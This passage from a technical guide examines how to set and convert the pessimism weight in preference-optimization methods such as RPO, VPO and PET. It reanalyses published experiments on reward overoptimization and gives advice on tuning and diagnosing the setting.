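The table converts common forms to $\eta$, the weight on the policy's value when the comparison loss is an average. Here $c$ is the coefficient of an SFT loss added to the average DPO loss, and $T$ is the number of tokens in a response.

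| Form | Equivalent $\eta$ |
|---|---|
| SFT loss summed over tokens, with coefficient $c$ | $c/\beta$ |
| SFT loss averaged over tokens, with coefficient $c$ | $c/(\beta T)$ |
| Value with weight $\alpha$, comparison loss summed over $N$ pairs | $\alpha/N$ |
| Value with weight 1, average comparison loss with weight $b$ | $1/b$ |

PET, which fine-tunes a reward model against best-of-$n$ sampling, uses the last form. Its experiments used $b=10$, so $\eta=0.1$. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* cites the original DPO experiments for this value, but in those experiments 0.1 is the weight on the KL divergence, a different quantity.

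Published values can be hard to convert to $\eta$. For offline VPO, Cen and colleagues tried $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 10 and chose 1. Their formula sums the loss, so $\eta$ would be about 0.0003 for 3,000 pairs. But training code usually averages the loss over each batch, which would make $\eta$ 1.

RPO has a similar ambiguity. Liu and colleagues give $\eta=0.005$ for both of their models, but their list of settings gives "eta" as 0.01 and 0.05, which are probably values of $\beta$. In the gradient for one comparison, $\eta$ is added to the weight on the preferred response. That weight is near 0.5 early in training, so an $\eta$ of 0.005 changes it by only 1%. Yet the preferred responses had notably higher log-probabilities under RPO than under DPO. If 0.005 was the whole coefficient $c$, $\eta$ was 0.5 for one model and 0.1 for the other, which would explain the difference better. Anyone who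 copies a weight from a paper should check the code for the factors $\beta$, $N$ and $T$.

### What the theory prescribes

Theorem 5.3 of Liu and colleagues sets $\eta$ to $\sqrt{24\log(M/\delta)/N}$ divided by $(1+e^{R_{\max}})^2$, where $M$ measures the size of the reward class. Their larger dataset, UltraFeedback, has about 60,000 prompts with one pair of responses each. The table uses $N=60{,}000$ and $\log(M/\delta)=10$, which corresponds to about 1,100 candidate reward models. The last column replaces $(1+e^{R_{\max}})^2$ with the smaller factor $\kappa$, as the tighter version of the proof allows.

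| Reward range $R_{\max}$ | Published formula | With $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0046 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0066 |
| 5 | 0.000003 | 0.0004 |

The first entry is close to 0.005 only by coincidence. It assumes a range of 1, which means that the best response beats the worst only 73% of the time. At the more realistic range of 5, the published formula gives a weight about 1,800 times smaller than 0.005, and the version with $\kappa$ gives a weight 12 times smaller than 0.005.

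The size of the class matters just as much. A 7-billion-parameter reward model has far more than 1,100 distinguishable settings. If $\log(M/\delta)$ were 7 billion (one unit per parameter), the published formula would give an $\eta$ of 0.075 at a range of 5 and 121 at a range of 1. The theory therefore gives little guidance on the value of $\eta$, though it does imply that $\eta$ should shrink like $1/\sqrt N$ as data accumulate, if nothing else changes.

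The published settings don't follow even this scaling. The second RPO dataset has about 7,000 pairs, so its weight should have been about three times larger than the first dataset's, but tuning gave 0.005 for both.

### Choosing the weight

A reasonable starting point is $\eta=1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.004 for 60,000 comparisons and 0.012 for 7,000. Because the published weights may be as high as 0.5 or 1, the sweep should extend much further above this value than below it, for example from a tenth of it to a few hundred times it. The sweep should also include $\eta=0$ as the baseline for measuring the benefit of pessimism.

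For each weight, developers can compute the comparison loss on held-out data. This loss must exclude the SFT term, because totals that include it are not comparable across weights. A clear rise in held-out loss means the penalty is overriding preferences that the data support. The drop in training log-likelihood relative to $\eta=0$ estimates the slack that the weight implies. With 60,000 comparisons, a rise of 0.001 in the average training loss is a slack of 60.

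Held-out comparisons rule out large weights well but small ones poorly. In the running example, people compared a with b 100 times and c with b four times. Suppose c's true advantage over b is −0.5. One reward model estimates this advantage at 1.10, so the policy chooses c, and another estimates it at −1.10, so the policy chooses a. If held-out comparisons have the same proportions as the training data, the two models' average losses differ by only 0.01. That difference would reach two standard errors only with about 1,700 held-out comparisons.

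The final choice must therefore be based on responses sampled from the trained policies. A judge that played no part in training should compare these responses on new prompts, in random order, at several points during training. If people supplied the labels, people are the best judges. In a simulation where a model supplied the labels, that same model is the right judge of statistical overoptimization, because its preferences are the ground truth from which the data were sampled.

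Developers should plot the judge's score against the learned reward and against the KL divergence from the reference policy. For DPO-style methods, the learned reward and the KL divergence are nearly the same measure, because the average of the implied reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ over the policy's own responses is exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

These tests need more prompts than most papers use. A test needs about 540 prompts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 56% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 2,200 if the true win rate is 53%.

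Choosing among weights also creates a small optimizer's curse. Suppose five weights all perform as well as DPO, and each is compared with DPO on a separate set of 150 prompts. The best-scoring weight will appear to win about 55% of the time. Using fresh prompts for the final comparison removes this bias.

### How much RPO gains over DPO

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. They used the preferred responses as the SFT target and gave DPO the same learning rate, batch size and $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 200 test prompts that the researchers had not used to choose $\eta$, and 150 remained after they discarded unusable judgements. RPO won 56.0% of the comparisons with DPO on Mistral and 54.0% on Gemma.

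The 95% intervals are roughly 48% to 64% and 46% to 62%. Pooling the two gives 55%, with an interval of 49% to 61%, so the results are consistent with no difference. (The win rates of each pair of methods add up to 100%, so ties must count as half a win, which would narrow the intervals slightly.)

The table compares the same models on two chat benchmarks. MT-Bench has 160 questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, and the table gives the length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model, in percent. The "released" column gives results for the public models whose training recipe the experiment followed.

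| Test | Starting model | Released DPO model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.20 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval | 7.2 | 13.2 | 21.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval | 8.4 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

RPO is ahead in every row, but by small margins. On AlpacaEval, the two Mistral models trained with DPO differ by 8 points, although they share a starting model and a dataset. RPO beats the better of them by 2.1 points, measured with a single random seed.

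The strongest result comes from a variant that averages the SFT loss over tokens. It solved 49.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the starting model. With 1,319 test problems, its lead over DPO is about 2.4 standard errors. The variant also beat DPO on easy science questions (79.1% against 75.7%) and on the "Plus" version of a basic programming test (46.3% against 43.9%). The two methods tied on the ordinary version of that test and were almost equal on hard science questions. Pang and colleagues also found that adding an SFT term helped in mathematics.

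### Whether the gains come from pessimism

If RPO outperforms DPO, that doesn't prove pessimism caused the improvement. Liu and colleagues also point to the higher log-probability of preferred responses under RPO as a sign that it reduces overoptimization. But the SFT term directly maximizes that log-probability, so the log-probability would rise whether or not the reward model had been overrating anything. A better test would measure whether the policy still moves towards poorly tested responses that an independent judge considers bad.

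The VPO experiment has a similar problem. Cen and colleagues trained two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Flan-T5-XL on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired the correct answer to each training question with each of three wrong ones, and used the correct answers as the SFT target. They measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps, up to 3,000. DPO's accuracy dropped substantially after 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. VPO outperformed both DPO and IPO, a related method, on all three models.

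This is good evidence that the SFT term makes long training safer, but weaker evidence about uncertain rewards, because the model only had to output one letter and every wrong letter appeared in a comparison with the right one. DPO may have failed by overfitting the training questions, or by moving probability to outputs that were not answers. The experiment also lacks a model trained by SFT alone on the correct answers, which would show whether the preference loss contributed anything.

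Their bandit simulations test pessimism more directly, since the true rewards are known. One problem had ten responses with random rewards, and the other had 50 responses whose rewards were linear in ten features. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO lost less reward than maximum likelihood at every dataset size, and both improved with more data. The same policy served as the reference policy, the calibration policy and the source of the data, which is the most favourable case for the method.

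### Tests that push the policy harder

The benefits of pessimism are clearest when the policy is optimized hard enough for an ordinary method to fail. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* trained policies with PPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human summaries. The policy and the reward model were both 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model judged each policy's summaries against the human ones.

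| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins over human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Original | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| After PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| After PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO on the original reward model fails badly, and PET prevents the failure. The policy trained with PET moves very far from the reference and still writes good summaries, which supports the view that distance alone is a poor measure of risk. However, PPO on the original reward model with an ordinary KL penalty does about as well here, and using both PET and the KL penalty is worse than using either alone.

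The summarization experiment in the previous section showed the same pattern. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) performed about as well as DPO at standard settings and much better only when the penalty was weak or training ran too long. In both experiments, pessimism mainly protected against badly chosen settings.

The best-of-$n$ results for PET are harder to interpret. This table shows the percentage of wins over human summaries.

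| Responses sampled | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 28.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 |
| After PET | 38.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 36.8 |

At 64 samples, PET raises the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. If this gain came from preventing overoptimization, it should grow with the number of samples $n$, but results with the original reward model improve with more samples, and the gap is smallest at 128. PET may instead have produced a better reward model for this task, perhaps because it trained the model on the policy's own responses as well as on the comparisons.

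### Comparisons by other researchers

The same paper compared PET followed by PPO with several earlier methods, using two random seeds. On IMDB, the policy continues film reviews. The score is the probability that the continuation is positive according to the model that also supplied the preference labels, so it is the true reward.

| Method | TL;DR, wins over human summaries | IMDB score |
|---|---|---|
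| RPO | 33.6 | 93.1 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 95.0 |
| χPO | 38.2 | 93.0 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.5 | 92.0 |
| PET, then PPO | 41.4 | 96.1 |

RPO does worse than DPO on both tasks, the opposite of the result in the RPO paper. This is evidence against RPO, but it isn't conclusive. The developers of a competing method ran the comparison, using RPO's public code without its chat template. A weight that suits a 7-billion-parameter chat model may also be wrong for a small summarizer. Imitating the preferred summaries could also be a poor target, since a preferred summary can still be mediocre.

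PET's lead is also uncertain. In direct comparisons on TL;DR, it beat DPO 50.1% of the time with the first seed and 51.2% on average across both seeds. On IMDB, its two runs scored 98.3 and 93.9, and the second score was below DPO's.

Other evidence on the SFT term is also mixed. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that it lowered the AlpacaEval win rate when used alone. In experiments on Llama and Mistral models, Barla and colleagues (2026) found that DPO with an SFT term performed worse than both χPO and their ensemble. Across these studies, the SFT term helps most consistently in mathematics, where the preferred responses are known to be correct and are therefore worth imitating.

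### A newer test with verifiable answers

Most of these experiments use models and judges from 2023 and 2024. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pessimism on reasoning problems, where responses can be checked for correctness instead of scored by a judge. They sampled up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected one with a reward model. With several reward models, including some from 2025, the selected responses showed the same rise and fall in accuracy as the number of samples grew.

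One method penalizes individual responses instead of searching for a least favourable reward model. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then uses the prediction error to measure how unfamiliar a response is. On GSM8K, when the reward model alone selected responses, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%.

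Yu and colleagues also varied the share of the final score that came from the penalty.

| Share given to the penalty | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at 512 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 |

The language-model papers on RPO, VPO and PET lack a sweep like this. The sweep shows that accuracy at heavy optimization is far more sensitive to the weight than peak accuracy is, so developers should tune the weight at the level of optimization they intend to use.

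In the last row, the penalty alone beats both the reward model and the combination of the two. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone, and ended at 22.1% with the penalty alone and 11.0% with both. The penalty can't make a reward model useful if its scores are mostly misleading. Part of the penalty's success may also come from the answer format. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest was long and wrong, and it looked unfamiliar because it ignored the required format.

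This experiment confirms that overoptimization still occurs with newer reward models and that a penalty for unfamiliar responses can reduce it. It does not test RPO, VPO, χPO or PET, and its language model is small. Of the offline experiments described so far, only the mathematics study by Pang and colleagues used a language model with more than 13 billion parameters.

### Recognizing a wrong setting

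| Observation | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward rises while independent scores fall | Too little pessimism | Raise $\eta$ or stop earlier |
| Independent scores fall at every $\eta$ | A blind spot shared by the whole reward class | Collect comparisons of the responses the policy now favours |
| Responses barely differ from the baseline's, and the comparison loss stays near 0.69 | Too much pessimism | Lower $\eta$ |
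| The policy does no better than SFT on the baseline's responses | Too much pessimism, or a poor baseline | Lower $\eta$, then change the baseline |
| Losses oscillate and neighbouring checkpoints differ widely | An unstable game | Slow the policy updates, or fit the reward model for longer between them |

A model that rates all responses equally has a comparison loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Too much pessimism looks different when the preferred responses are the SFT target, because the policy then moves away from the reference policy and towards imitating those responses. Comparing the policy with a model trained by SFT alone reveals this.

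Falling scores from the independent judge can also come from ordinary overfitting. If the loss on held-out comparisons rises too, the model is probably memorizing the training pairs, and fewer passes through the data may fix it. If the held-out loss stays low while the judge's scores fall, the errors are on responses that the comparisons don't cover, which is the case pessimism is meant to handle.
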